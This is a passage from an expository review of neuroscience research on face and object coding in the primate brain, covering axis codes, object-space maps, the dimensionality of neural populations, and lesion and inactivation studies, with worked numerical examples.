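The two neurons respond identically to every face from the average to the stored example, so a steady rise in firing isn't enough to establish an axis code. Their responses differ for the last two faces, which lie on either side of the stored example, at right angles to the axis. The axis neuron fires as much for these faces as for the example, although they look quite different, while the stored-example neuron fires much less.

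Chang and Tsao tested this prediction. While still recording from a neuron, they calculated its preferred axis and generated 144 faces that varied along this axis and along a direction at right angles to it. In 22 neurons, the response varied on average only 8.5 per cent as much along the second direction as along the first. An axis model also predicted responses to new faces better than a stored-example model, explaining 57 per cent of the variance against 42 per cent. Noise in the recordings limited any model to about 71 per cent.

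A neuron that responds according to a face's distance from a stored example can appear to be tuned to an axis if the example is far enough from the average face. If the example is 5 units from the average face, moving 5 units sideways from the average increases the distance to the example to 7.1. If it is 50 units away, the same step increases the distance only to 50.2, so the neuron's response hardly changes. Chang and Tsao therefore also simulated neurons whose examples were twice as far from the average as real faces usually are. The recorded neurons still had flatter tuning than the simulated ones.

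The result also explains some neurons in the anterior patch that had seemed to detect particular people, because they responded to only a few individuals, whichever way the head was turned. These neurons also had flat tuning at right angles to their axis, but they fired only for faces far along it. If the axis neuron in the table were silent whenever the formula gave less than 25, it would not respond to most faces but would still respond equally to (7, 1) and (−1, 7). This would explain why such neurons often respond to several people who look nothing like each other.

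Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary also titled *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim that this work cracked the code for recognising individual faces. They point out that researchers had long proposed that populations of neurons encode faces, and that the idea of a neuron that fires for only one face is a straw man. This is a fair objection to how the finding's novelty was presented. It is a weaker objection to the flat tuning itself, because the alternative in that test was a neuron with graded responses around a stored example, which many models of object recognition use.

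Every dimension in this space describes a face, so the axis code is compatible with a face module unless the same axes also describe chairs and clocks.

### Placing the face patches on a map of objects

Bao, She and colleagues (2020), in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, proposed a space that includes chairs and clocks. They ran pictures of 51 objects, each from 24 angles, through AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify photographs. They applied principal component analysis to the activity in one of its later layers. Of the two main dimensions, one ran roughly from stubby to spiky objects and the other roughly from inanimate to animate ones.

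These dimensions divide objects into four groups. Faces and bodies are both animate, but faces are stubby and bodies, with their limbs, are spiky. Patches that preferred each were already known in the inferotemporal cortex. Bao and colleagues found a third network of patches, in previously unmapped tissue, that preferred spiky inanimate objects. Only stubby inanimate objects still had no known network, so the researchers looked for one with fMRI and found it. In Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, Bao says that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a deep network had predicted a previously unknown feature of the brain that turned out to be real.

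The four networks appeared in sequence at three successive stages of the inferotemporal cortex, and neurons' responses depended less on viewing angle at later stages. Single neurons followed an axis code in the general object space. BSPL's seminar summary, *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (2021), explains that the researchers could reconstruct objects reasonably well by pooling the responses of all four networks, as Chang and Tsao had done for faces.

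On this account, the face patch is the part of a repeating map that prefers stubby, animate things. The successful prediction is good evidence for the account. The location of known patches in different quarters of the space is much weaker evidence, because two axes divide any set of objects into quarters and every patch has to fall in one of them. Four networks in a consistent order could also be four modules in a row, as could Konkle and Caramazza's zones for animacy and size.

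The two dimensions also don't explain why the face neurons in the 2006 recordings responded so weakly to most other things. A curled-up cat is stubby and animate, so if only these two properties mattered, it should excite a face neuron almost as much as a face does. Single neurons depend on more than two dimensions of the object space, and the other dimensions may explain this selectivity. If so, the two-dimensional map explains the location of the face patches better than it explains the responses of their neurons.

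Tree shrews are small mammals closely related to primates. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* reports single neurons that preferred different parts of the same object space, including some that preferred faces. Neurons in V2, the second cortical stage of vision, already had preferred axes in several quarters of the space. A preference for one region of object space therefore doesn't require a late, specialised patch like those in monkeys.

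### Looking for the same axes in people

Human scans have supported the animacy axis more clearly than the stubby–spiky one. Coggan and Tong (2023), in *Spikiness and animacy as potential organizing principles of human ventral visual cortex*, showed people the pictures that Bao and colleagues had shown to monkeys. Spikiness and animacy both affected activity across large parts of the object areas, but the scans did not show a clear series of complete maps. Preferences for spikiness and animacy were also hard to separate from those for faces, bodies and houses.

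Faces are usually compact and bodies usually have limbs, so in ordinary pictures the stubby–spiky axis is confounded with the difference between faces and bodies. Yargholi and Op de Beeck (2023), in *Category Trumps Shape as an Organizational Principle of Object Space in the Human Occipitotemporal Cortex*, used pictures in which the ratio of length to width did not distinguish faces from bodies. Animacy partly explained the patterns of activity, but the length-to-width ratio did not. Faces and bodies formed separate clusters regardless of their proportions.

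This is a serious but not decisive problem for applying the monkey map to people. An object can be elongated without being spiky, like a smooth rod, or the reverse, like a starfish, so a test of proportions only partly tests spikiness. Spiky objects may also belong to different categories from stubby ones. The experiment in *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices* therefore pairs inanimate objects from the same broad category, such as a tripod and a camera, and matches simple image properties such as brightness.

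The axes could also be just two of many that would organise the cortex equally well. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* reports a human study comparing animacy and real-world size with 13 other properties. The researchers reasoned that the fundamental properties should produce the smoothest maps and explain the responses best. Many aspects of the animacy and size layout also held for more varied, natural pictures, but the layout was more complicated than the three zones Konkle and Caramazza had described.

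### Predicting a preference for faces from other objects

If face neurons encode axes of a general object space, their responses to chairs and clocks should predict their responses to faces. For example, a neuron that fires 4 spikes a second for a spiky object, 8 for an intermediate one and 12 for a round one should fire 20 for a face that lies two steps further along the same axis. If the neuron belonged to a strict face module, there would be no reason to expect this, because its responses to objects would be by-products.

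In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) measured how neurons in and around the face patches of macaques responded to hundreds of objects. The responses to non-faces were graded and predicted how strongly each neuron preferred faces. They also gave information about the neuron's tuning that its responses to faces alone did not. Features from artificial networks trained on objects in general explained the link with face preference better than features from networks trained on faces did, while colour and simple shape could not explain it. The researchers concluded that a face neuron is best described by its direction in a space that covers all objects.

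That conclusion is stronger than the prediction alone supports, because a face detector's weak responses to face-like objects could also predict its preference for faces. The networks trained on objects performed better, which is harder to explain with a strict modular account and agrees with the human scans of Ratan Murty and colleagues. But the features that best predict a preference for faces over objects may not be the ones that distinguish one face from another.

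### A code that changes after a tenth of a second

Shi and colleagues tested whether face neurons use the same axis for faces and other objects. They showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each picture with 60 features from AlexNet. They then estimated two axes for each neuron, one from its responses to faces and one from its responses to the other objects. If face neurons use a single general code, the two axes should point in the same direction.

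In the middle patch, the object axes of most neurons pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, as Vinken and colleagues would predict. The face axes pointed in many directions, and neither axis could predict responses to the other kind of stimulus. When the researchers applied the same analysis to artificial units, each of which has only one axis, the face and object axes were correlated, so the mismatch in neurons was not simply due to faces occupying a small part of the space.

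The timing explains the difference. A neuron's face axis and object axis agreed between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. At around 100 milliseconds, the face axes changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62 per cent of neurons in the middle patch, the face axes reversed direction along the two main dimensions of object space. The object axes stayed the same throughout.

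Suppose x measures how face-like a picture is, with values from 0 to 2 for objects and from 3 to 5 for faces. Early on, a neuron might fire 10 + 4x spikes a second to every picture, which gives 22 to 30 for faces. After the switch, its rate for faces might be 30 − 4x, so the faces with the highest x now evoke the weakest responses. Averaged over two phases of equal length, the neuron fires 20 spikes a second for every face, so it seems not to distinguish between them. Chang and Tsao averaged responses from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so the axes they found must come mostly from the later phase.

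The early code is useful for detecting faces, and the later one for telling them apart. After the switch, neurons became sensitive to additional features, such as the distance between the eyes. Capturing 90 per cent of the variance in the population's responses then took about 91 dimensions, up from about 79. The later responses allowed better reconstructions of individual faces when many neurons were used, but the early responses did better with only a few, because they concentrate on the dimensions along which faces vary most. A decoder trained on one phase failed completely on the other.

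A strong response was not enough to trigger the switch. Animal bodies with the faces removed evoked stronger responses than some faces did but left the neurons' axes unchanged, while some degraded faces triggered the switch despite evoking weak responses. Monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces less consistently, and objects that only look like faces had weaker effects. The switch came later in the anterior patch than in the middle one, so the switch in the middle patch did not depend on a signal from the anterior patch. The researchers suspect that local connections cause the switch, and a simple model in which neurons inhibit their neighbours reproduced the reversal.

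Shi and colleagues say that their results resolve the dispute, because face neurons start with a general code and then switch to one specific to faces. The recordings show that a single fixed axis cannot describe these neurons. It is less clear whether the switch depends on machinery specific to faces, because neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for the stimuli they preferred, though usually more weakly. Mutual inhibition between neurons with similar preferences could cause this change for any kind of object, so a general process could produce the face-specific code. Familiarity can also change an axis. Shi and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which the axes of face neurons changed late in the response to familiar faces, whereas the original work on the axis code had used only unfamiliar ones.

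### Axes and regions in the human brain

Researchers had reported signs of axis coding in human fMRI, but a voxel's response can rise along an axis even if few of its neurons' responses do. Electrodes inside the skull provide more direct evidence. *A neural computational framework for visual object coding in the human brain*, a conference abstract by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports recordings from the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the human face area, and from the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory. The ventral temporal cortex showed strong axis coding for objects.

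Neurons in the medial temporal lobe, by contrast, responded to stimuli within a limited region of a feature space that the researchers built using the axes from the ventral temporal cortex. Such a neuron resembles the stored-example neuron in the table more than the axis neuron, except that its region may contain several different objects. A neuron could come to respond this way by combining inputs from many axis neurons and firing only when enough of them are active together. The electrode sites with axis coding were also more strongly synchronised with the medial temporal lobe. This is consistent with a transfer of information between the two, although synchrony alone does not show its direction.

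The human evidence for axes is still weaker than the monkey evidence in one respect. Cao and colleagues recorded single neurons only in the medial temporal lobe. In the ventral temporal cortex they used intracranial EEG, which combines the activity of many neurons around each electrode. If half the neurons near an electrode responded to one stored example and half to another, their combined signal could still rise steadily along part of the line between the two. Ruling this out would require recording single neurons in the human face area and testing them with faces that differ only at right angles to their axes, as Chang and Tsao did in monkeys.

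## Recordings from large populations of neurons

Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of neurons recorded at different times and combined afterwards. That method shows how each neuron responds to a face, but not which neurons' activity rises and falls together from moment to moment. Newer probes and microscopes record hundreds to as many as a million neurons at once, so researchers can count the variables needed to describe their joint activity. Most of these recordings come from the navigation system, the motor cortex and the early visual cortex of mice rather than from face patches, so they are better evidence on whether brains use low-dimensional codes at all than on whether the face area does.

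### Principal components and the participation ratio

The usual first step is principal component analysis (PCA). Researchers subtract each neuron's average rate and calculate the covariance of each pair of neurons, which measures how strongly they vary together. The first principal component is the direction in activity space along which activity varies most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on, until there are as many components as neurons.

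Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The first principal component weights them equally and has a variance of 9. The second is the difference between them and has a variance of 1. One variable, in effect the neurons' average rate, therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance. The procedure is the same for 1,000 neurons or for the units of a language model.

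Researchers have no agreed rule for how many components to count. Some count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 90 per cent. Others use the participation ratio,

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one component. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, D is (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. If ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, D is 10. The squares give large variances more weight, so D is smaller when a few components dominate.

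| Variances of the components | Participation ratio | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7, 7, 1 | 2.27 | 2 |
| 9, 3, 3 | 2.27 | 3 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 … 1/10,000 | 58 | about 3,760 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9 … 1/10,000² | 2.5 | 6 |

The second and third rows come from *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* by Wang, Mai and colleagues. The two clouds of points have the same participation ratio, but one is flat and the other is long and thin. The fourth row matters more for the disputes below, because the two ways of counting give results for it that differ by a factor of more than 60.

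Both ways count straight axes, so they estimate a manifold's embedding dimension rather than its intrinsic one.

### The head-direction ring and the grid-cell torus

The best examples of a low-dimensional code are in cells that track an animal's heading and location. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the activity of head-direction cells in mice forms a ring. Recordings during sleep make it unlikely that this ring simply reflects behaviour, although any cells that follow an animal's heading would trace a ring because heading is circular. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes recordings from the postsubiculum, an area with many head-direction cells, and analyses them with a method that measures distances along the cloud of points instead of straight through it. While the animals were awake, the angle around the ring gave the same tuning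 curves as the real heading. In REM sleep, when the head-direction system is cut off from the outside world, the researchers could still read an internal heading, which drifted around the ring.

In fruit flies, this ring is also physical, because the compass neurons form a ring in the brain. The review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* describes how the peak of activity shifts smoothly as the fly turns. The fly's compass is therefore both a map and a low-dimensional code. In rodents, neighbouring head-direction cells can prefer quite different headings, so a cell's location in the tissue need not match its position on the ring.

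Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire whenever an animal is at one of the points of a hexagonal grid across the floor. In some groups of grid cells, the cells' grids have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in how far they are shifted. Physiologists call such a group a module, without implying a region with a sharp edge. If a rat moves by exactly one spacing along a line of the grid, every cell in the group returns to its earlier firing rate, so the point that represents the group's activity returns to where it started. The same happens along a second line at 60 degrees to the first. A surface that closes on itself in two directions like this is a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

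Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in six groups of grid cells from three rats. In one group of 149 cells, they first reduced the activity to six principal components. About six would be expected, because the simplest hexagonal pattern is the sum of three sets of stripes, and each set needs two axes. They then replaced each point in the resulting cloud with a ball, let the balls grow until they merged, and tracked which holes appeared and how long each lasted. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six groups showed these features while the rats searched for food in an open box.

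The torus also persisted when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the grids of individual cells. Cells kept their places on the torus. Their firing patterns on it had an average correlation of 0.79 between the two environments, compared with 0.01 after shuffling. The torus was also present in five of the six groups during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still. Because the mice moved along only one dimension, the two-dimensional structure of the code did not come from the task.

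However, the torus may be visible partly because of neural oscillations. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found from real data and a simple model that these oscillations play a key role.

Gardner and colleagues built the torus from the cells' firing without using their positions in the brain, so the result does not depend on how the cells are arranged there. The first reports on grid cells found that neighbouring cells share a spacing and orientation but fire at different places, which suggested that cells are not arranged in the brain by their position on the torus. Later imaging by Gu and colleagues found some local order in where neighbouring cells fire.

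### Motor cortex during reaching

Single neurons in the motor cortex respond in complicated ways while a monkey reaches, and many do not follow any obvious property of the movement. Churchland and colleagues (2012) found a simpler pattern in the population. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* gives their model as

dX/dt = MX

where X is the activity of the population and M is a table of numbers that turns the current activity into its rate of change. Churchland's team restricted M so that the change is always at right angles to the activity itself, which makes the point travel in circles. In two dimensions, if the activity is (1, 0), the change might be (0, 1), and when the activity reaches (0, 1) the change becomes (−1, 0). The fit thus describes a movement as a few rotations, instead of as a separate time course for each neuron.

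However, if neurons peak one after another in the same order on every reach, that sequence alone is enough to produce a rotation in activity space. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* proposes that a wave of activity passing across the cortex produces such a sequence. In that case, neurons that peak at similar points in the rotation would also tend to be close together in the tissue. This layout would reflect when neurons fire rather than which stimuli they prefer, so it would not be a map in the sense used for V1.

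The number of dimensions is also little help in predicting how a population's activity changes over time. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* found that activity during the two movements had similar numbers of dimensions but different dynamics.

Gallego and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a few patterns of joint activity, called neural modes, are the building blocks of movement. If so, different movements should use the same manifold, as *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) argued they do. One can test this by comparing how many dimensions each task needs with how many all the tasks need together. Two tasks that need five dimensions each share a manifold if they also need five together, and have entirely separate manifolds if they need ten. *Regional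 specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025) reports that the manifolds changed substantially between tasks in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, but not in the primary motor or somatosensory cortex. So the proposal may hold for the areas closest to the muscles and the skin but not for the premotor cortex.

The motor cortex has a coarse map of the body, as the earlier evidence on the hand, foot and mouth areas shows. A neural mode instead gives a weight to every recorded neuron regardless of its location, and neurons with similar weights can be far apart. To test whether modes constrain what the population can learn, researchers have an animal move a cursor through a brain-computer interface.

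### A long tail of dimensions in visual cortex

Activity in the visual cortex looks much less simple. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. They repeated the images to separate the variance due to the images from noise. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n, as in the fourth row of the table. The natural images have a similar pattern of variance, but the result persisted when the researchers removed that pattern from them. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* reports a similar decline in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons, too few to estimate the rate of decline with confidence.

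A fall of 1/n is close to a theoretical limit on how slowly the variance can fall. Suppose that a stimulus varies around a circle, and that component k goes up and down k times per turn. Its slope is k times as steep as that of a component of the same size that goes up and down once, so the variance of its slope is k² times its own variance. If the component's variance falls as 1/k, the variance of its slope rises in proportion to k, and the total over all components has no upper limit. An arbitrarily small change in the stimulus could then change the activity completely. To prevent this, the variance has to fall faster than 1/k³. If stimuli can vary in d independent ways, the exponent must exceed 1 + 2/d, which is close to 1 for natural images because they vary in so many ways. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the mouse code has about as many dimensions as it can have while similar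 images still evoke similar activity.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) argues that estimates of small components are unreliable when there are more neurons than trials, and applies new estimators to mouse visual cortex. It finds a "broken" power law, in which the later components shrink faster than the early ones. For example, if the variance fell as 1/n for the first 100 components and as 1/n² after that, the last 9,000 of 10,000 components would hold about 1.5 per cent of the variance, compared with nearly a quarter if it fell as 1/n throughout. The leading components also encoded visual features with far higher fidelity than single neurons did, and models of the visual cortex predicted them more than 25 per cent better.

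The result makes a description with a moderate number of dimensions more plausible for mouse V1, but "substantially lower-dimensional" here means lower than Stringer's estimate, not as low as the two or three variables of the navigation system.

According to *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, dimensions with high variance change slowly across the cortical surface in both mice and humans, while those with low variance form fine patterns. Neighbouring neurons therefore tend to respond similarly along the high-variance dimensions and differently along the low-variance ones. The same tissue can contain both a smooth map and a scattered arrangement, and a scanner with large voxels will mostly detect the map. That would help to explain why analyses of single voxels find only a few dimensions.

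### Does the number level off?

If the code is low-dimensional, recording more neurons should eventually stop adding dimensions. But Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, though more slowly while the rats were receiving a stimulus.

Larger recordings suggest that the line bends. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity across brain areas*, rewrite the participation ratio for N neurons as

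D = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

Here v is the spread (standard deviation) of the neurons' variances, m is their average covariance and s is the spread of their covariances, each divided by the average variance. Suppose v is 1, m is 0.01 and s is 0.05, so that most pairs of neurons are very weakly correlated. Then 300 neurons give a D of about 108, 1,000 give 218 and 10,000 give 357. D cannot exceed 1/(m² + s²), or about 385. With few neurons, D grows almost linearly, so small recordings cannot reveal this limit.

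Dahmen and colleagues estimated these quantities in 26 recordings, averaging 319 neurons each, from the visual cortex of mice facing a blank grey screen. They first divided each recording into periods of roughly steady activity, because switching between states makes many neurons change together. Within a state, the spread of the covariances mattered much more than their average. Extrapolating from the formula, they found that D levels off by a few thousand neurons, far fewer than the local tissue contains. The extrapolation assumes that the neurons they missed behave like those they recorded. They checked the method on a separate imaging dataset from the frontal cortex, where predictions based on 275 neurons agreed well with measurements from up to 10,000.

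Wang and colleagues also found a ceiling when they imaged nearly the whole brain of larval zebrafish, although each of the roughly 2,000 spots they followed probably contained several neurons.

Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*. They imaged one million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that the number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons. Half the variance lay within 16 dimensions related to the animal's behaviour. The other half was spread over the remaining dimensions, which were fine-grained, spanned the cortex and did not match any of the mouse's visible behaviour.

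Much of this conflict could come from differences in how studies count components. In the last row of the table, the participation ratio stays at or below 2.5 even with infinitely many components, because the later ones have so little variance. A method that counts every reliably recurring component would keep finding more. Manley's neurons also came from the whole cortex, and distant areas may carry signals that a local recording misses. But the counting method may not explain everything. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis as a tool to characterize neural dimensionality*, a 2026 preprint about one way of extracting reliable signals from spontaneous activity, reports that the growth is bounded.

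The 16 dimensions are enough to predict half the variance. The others together hold the remaining half, though most hold very little. Like the many small dimensions in human scans, they are evidence against a low-dimensional code only if other brain areas use them. Other areas could use them, because a signal too faint to see in single neurons can be very reliable when another area sums the activity of a million neurons.

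### How the experiment can make activity look simple

As with four categories of picture, a small number of reaches limits how many dimensions the researchers can find. Suppose a monkey reaches to eight targets, and the researchers average the activity over repeated reaches to each one. If each reach lasts 600 milliseconds and smoothing makes values less than 150 milliseconds apart almost the same, there are about four separate values per reach, or 32 in all. A recording of 1,000 neurons therefore cannot show many more than 32 dimensions, and a finding of ten reflects the task as much as the motor cortex.

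Slow changes in firing rate can also look like a low-dimensional code. If 1,000 unconnected neurons have rates that each drift up and down at random, the first principal component of a single long recording will hold about 61 per cent of the variance and the second about 15 per cent, and the participation ratio will be about 2.5. The variances follow the last row of the table. This happens because any two slow drifts usually look correlated, by chance, over a limited period.

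The principal components of smooth data also have misleading shapes. The first rises or falls once over the recording, tracing half a wave, the second completes a full wave, and later ones oscillate faster. Shinn (2023) drew attention to these phantom oscillations, which appear even when nothing in the brain oscillates. In their commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) stress that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical features of the data and don't always agree with the most intuitive explanation. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, which for smooth data are waves. Two waves a quarter of a cycle apart draw a loop, so a loop in the first two components is weak evidence for a rotation or a ring.

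A good control keeps the smoothness of each neuron's activity but destroys its relation to the activity of the others. Gardner and colleagues did this by shifting each cell's spikes in time by a random amount, 1,000 times. In every group recorded in the open box, the holes that identify a torus lasted longer in the real data than any hole in the shifted data. This objection is therefore much weaker against the grid-cell torus than against a pair of wavy components.

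Noise can make the count of dimensions too high or too low. If 100 neurons have the signal variances of 4, 1 and 1 from the first row, adding noise with a variance of 0.1 to each neuron raises the participation ratio from 2 to nearly 13, because the noise spreads over all 100 axes. Keeping only the components that stand out clearly from the noise gives a count of three, but this method would miss a fourth signal dimension with a variance of 0.02.

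### Mixed selectivity and classes of neuron

Neural activity with more dimensions than the variables it encodes can let downstream neurons distinguish more combinations of those variables. Let x be 1 for a face and 0 for a chair, and let y be 1 for an upright picture and 0 for an inverted one. If every neuron responds with a weighted sum of the two, such as 2x + y, the four combinations lie at the corners of a flat parallelogram in activity space. A downstream neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can pick out faces or upright pictures, but not "upright face or inverted chair", because those are opposite corners. Adding a neuron that fires only for upright faces, with response xy, lifts one corner out of the plane. The downstream neuron can then use the sum x + y − 2xy, which is 0 for upright faces and inverted chairs and 1 for the other two combinations.

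The extra neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to one variable depends on another. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found many such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember pairs of objects. The dimensionality of the population's activity was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes. This is evidence that the extra dimensions are useful, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the errors and the fall. With more dimensions, however, a downstream neuron that learns the rule for one combination of variables learns less about the others, so codes with fewer dimensions generalise better to new cases.

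If neurons mix variables at random, there are no separate kinds of neuron for a module to contain. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats making decisions that combined perception with reward size. When they sorted the neurons by their responses, they found distinct groups, each matching one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Neurons that send their output to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, carried the overall value of the choice. That group is a module in activity space, but its members share an output target rather than a location in the cortex, so a brain scan could miss it.

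The two findings come from different species, brain areas and tasks, so both may be right. Task complexity may matter too. In some simulated recurrent networks, where neurons send signals back to each other, the number of functional classes approaches the number of linear dimensions when those dimensions account for almost all the variance. Simple tasks could therefore produce clearer classes than complicated ones.

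### From manifolds to circuits

A manifold describes the joint activity of neurons but not the connections that produce it. In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) looked for systems in which researchers can link the activity to the connections. The fly's heading circuit is the easiest case because its wiring, anatomy and activity are all ring-shaped.

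Recordings in which neurons have varied responses and no obvious layout suggest low-rank connectivity. In the simplest version, the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is a product, aᵢbⱼ. Neuron i's total input from the network is then aᵢ × (b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …), where each r is a firing rate. The sum in brackets is the same for every neuron, so the connections among 1,000 neurons transmit just one variable, and 2,000 numbers specify all million connections. A second set of a and b values allows a second variable. The formula does not depend on the neurons' positions, so such a circuit can produce a low-dimensional code without a map or module.

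Dahmen and colleagues start from the more irregular connections of real cortex. In their models, stronger connections among neurons widen the spread of covariances and so lower the dimensionality. Small wiring patterns among two or three cells, such as a pair that connects in both directions, can also raise or lower it. In measurements from more than 32,000 pairs of neurons, they found that the patterns that affect dimensionality in the models are common in both mouse and human cortex. They did not change any connections experimentally, so the link from wiring to dimensionality still depends on the models.

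## Damage, stimulation and altered experience

A region can respond more strongly to faces than to other things without helping anyone recognise them. Scans and recordings show which activity accompanies seeing a face, but researchers have to change that activity to find out what it does. If people become worse at recognising faces after losing a patch of cortex, normal recognition depended on that patch. If stimulating the patch makes someone see a face that isn't there, activity in it is enough to start the experience, provided that the rest of the brain is working.

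### Losing faces and losing objects

Damage to the fusiform cortex can cause prosopagnosia, the loss of face recognition, while sparing recognition of most objects. This could happen simply because faces are harder to recognise. Suppose that all recognition draws on one general ability, and that recognising an object takes 50 units of it and recognising a face takes 80. Damage that reduces the ability from 100 units to 60 would then impair only face recognition, even though nothing in the brain is specific to faces.

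Busigny, Graf and colleagues (2010) tested this explanation in *Acquired prosopagnosia as a face-specific disorder*. They showed their patient a picture of an unfamiliar geometric shape, a common object or a car, then asked her to choose it from a pair. She did as well as people without brain damage, even when the two pictures were very similar. This result is also a problem for the low-dimensional reading, because losing dimensions that faces share with cars should have made the cars harder to tell apart. However, undamaged neurons elsewhere might carry the same dimensions.

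*What Is Special about Face Recognition?* (Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann, 1997) describes the opposite loss in C.K., a man who had great difficulty recognising objects and reading after a head injury but recognised upright faces normally. He did much worse than other people with upside-down faces, which suggests that recognising them depends partly on the system he had lost. The two kinds of patient show a double dissociation, in which either ability can fail while the other survives. Damage to a single general ability, however severe, could not produce C.K.'s pattern.

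But a double dissociation does not prove that faces have a module, because damage to a continuous map can produce one too. For example, the primary visual cortex contains a continuous map of the visual field, and injuries to different parts of it cause blindness in different parts of the field.

The same could happen in the object areas. In a hypothetical strip of cortex, the tissue that supports faces is centred at 0 millimetres, a second category at 4 and a third at 8. Each category's support falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. Destroying everything below 3 millimetres removes 93 per cent of the support for faces, 31 per cent for the second category and less than 1 per cent for the third. Destroying everything above 5 millimetres instead swaps the figures for faces and the third category. A doctor who tested only those two categories would find a clean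 double dissociation.

The map and module accounts differ here only in what they predict for the middle category, the stimuli next to faces on the map. If the map account is right, damage should partly impair perception of them. To test this, researchers need to know which stimuli these are and find small, well-placed lesions. Lesions from strokes and head injuries are usually large and irregular, and can cut fibres that connect other areas.

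### Silencing small patches in monkeys

Temporarily silencing a patch lets researchers compare the same brain with and without it, before the brain has had time to adjust. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, trained two macaques to judge whether a computer-generated face was male or female. Each face appeared for a tenth of a second, just to the left or right of where the monkey was looking, and the monkey answered with an eye movement.

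The researchers used optogenetics, injecting a virus that made neurons in and around the middle face patch produce a protein that reduces their firing under laser light. On half the trials, chosen at random, an optical fibre lit a region about 1 millimetre across. At face-selective sites, the light lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the visual field and had no significant effect for faces on the same side. At nearby sites with little preference for faces, it made no detectable difference, although it suppressed the neurons there just as much. The laser also had no effect in sessions before the virus injection, so tissue heating does not explain the result.

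The two-point loss is small, but the light removed only about a third of the spikes that a picture evoked at a typical site. When the researchers instead injected muscimol, a drug that silenced tissue about 3 millimetres across, accuracy differed by 5.5 points between the two sides of the visual field. Afraz and colleagues note that in other experiments, removing or cooling much larger parts of the inferotemporal cortex lowered monkeys' performance by only about 10 to 15 per cent.

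The experiment rules out the idea that all parts of the inferotemporal cortex contribute equally to telling faces apart. It is less clear why the face-selective parts contribute more. They might act as a gate that lets later areas analyse a face once it has been detected, which would give them a role specific to faces. Alternatively, any judgement might depend on whichever neurons carry the information it needs. Across 16 small regions, the loss of accuracy correlated about as strongly with how well a linear decoder could tell male from female faces there (−0.60) as with how strongly the region preferred faces (−0.57). Both properties were concentrated in the same millimetres of tissue, so the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

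Afraz and colleagues favour the second explanation, which needs no special rule for faces. This explanation implies that the face patch also helps to tell some other objects apart, but they did not test any task without faces.

In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017) used muscimol to silence the middle face patch while monkeys searched natural scenes. The monkeys became worse at detecting faces but not at detecting bodies or objects. This is good evidence for a module, although a detection test could miss a reduced ability to tell objects apart, such as an apple from an orange.

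Monkeys may also depend on the patch more for some tasks than for others. *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* reports that silencing face neurons changed how monkeys looked at a face in front of them, but not how they found faces in the periphery. The researchers silenced only some of the face neurons, and suggest that the rest may have been enough to find peripheral faces.

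### Stimulating the human face area

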